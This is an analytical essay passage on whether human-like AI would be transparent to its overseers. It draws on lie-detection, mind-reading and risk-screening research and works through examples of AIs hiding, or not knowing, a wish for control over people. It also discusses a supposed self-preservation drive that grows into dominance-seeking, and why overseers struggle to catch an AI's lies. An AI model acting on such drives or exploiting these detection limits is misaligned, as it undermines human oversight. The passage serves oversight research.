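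Minai is probably right that nobody can guarantee perfect behaviour, but faults that people tolerate in a neighbour may be intolerable in a product. Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions a day that affect somebody, and 99.99 per cent of them are acceptable. A single AI will do something unacceptable once every 100 days on average, which is less often than most colleagues do. A million copies will do 10,000 unacceptable things a day. Because the copies are alike, many could also make the same bad decision at the same time, unlike a town's careless drivers, who make their mistakes at different times.

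Minai also expects any generally intelligent agent to need a drive for self-preservation, which can develop into more specific drives such as seeking dominance. If so, experience of governing ambitious people would be relevant even to an AI that copied nothing from the brain. But he warns that an AI's "factory settings" for good behaviour could wear away as it learned, so an AI that met a standard on release would need to be rechecked for as long as it was in use.

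### How well people read one another

The hope that a human-like AI would be legible assumes that humans are legible to each other. Lie detection is a good test of this, because an AI's overseers will often need to know whether it is telling the truth. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people, without special training or equipment, judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly judged 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Professionals such as police officers did no better than anyone else.

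Suppose an AI makes 1,000 statements about its motives, of which 100 are lies, and an overseer judges them as accurately as the average person in these studies. She will catch 47 of the lies and wrongly reject 351 of the 900 true statements. Only 12 per cent of the 398 statements she calls lies will be lies, barely more than the 10 per cent she would find by picking statements at random.

Most of these studies involved strangers telling trivial lies, so their results may understate how well people read those they know. Familiarity helps somewhat. The psychologist William Ickes filmed pairs of people talking, had each person write down what they had been thinking at various moments, and asked the other to guess those thoughts. Strangers typically scored about 20 per cent of the possible points for accuracy, and close friends about 30.

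People detect lies much better when they can compare a story with evidence. In a 2002 study by Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues, students recalled how they had found out about a lie. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and hardly any had relied only on how the liar looked or sounded. In 2006 Maria Hartwig and colleagues taught police trainees to question suspects about the facts before revealing the evidence. The trainees judged 85 per cent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 per cent for untrained ones. Overseers could use the same method on an AI, with a complete record of its actions as evidence, but this too would work on an AI that was nothing like a person.

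Eth expects psychology and psychiatry to help screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. Screening works moderately well on people. Seena Fazel and colleagues reported in 2012 that 91 per cent of people rated low-risk for future violence committed no violent offence, but more than half of those rated higher-risk also committed none. An emulation would be easier to examine than a patient in one way, because psychiatrists could repeatedly restore it to the same state and test it with many different temptations. But they would still be observing it in a clinic, and the main concern is how it would behave once it had power.

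### Sincere but wrong

All this assumes that the AI knows its own motives and might hide them. An AI that had inherited the human tendency to self-deception might not know them. Suppose a company has 100 versions of a human-like AI, 20 of which want control over people. It asks each one whether it wants control, using a lie detector that never fails. If all 20 know that they do, the company catches every one. But if 15 of them sincerely believe they only want to help, the company catches only 5. Of the 95 that pass, 15 want control, which is about 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before the test.

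Self-deception could spoil other kinds of evidence. Neuroscientists often check their interpretation of a brain scan against what the person in the scanner reports feeling. Overseers might similarly train a program to recognise a wish for control inside an AI, using moments when the AI admitted to one as examples. The program could then miss the wish whenever the AI was unaware of it. It would be better to choose examples based on the AI's behaviour, but the overseers would then need to know the reasons for that behaviour.

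Human likeness would make the AI's account of itself more persuasive. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) reviews evidence that people apply social expectations to computers without meaning to, and that names, personalities and expressions of emotion strengthen the effect and influence how far people trust a system. An explanation such as "I took over the project because I was worried about the deadline" sounds complete because people say such things about themselves. It could still be wrong, just as the shoppers gave reasonable but mistaken explanations for their choice of stockings.

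An AI with copied social drives would be most tempted to flatter itself about its own character, and people seem worst at judging themselves where vanity is involved. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire found that people were better than their friends at judging how anxious they were, but their friends were better at judging how intelligent they were. Overseers of a human-like AI might likewise learn more from its colleagues than from the AI itself, provided those colleagues had seen it in situations where its motives affected its behaviour. Failed deliveries would show an AI that it had thought too well of a supplier, but too good an opinion of its own motives may go uncorrected until it has enough power to act on them.
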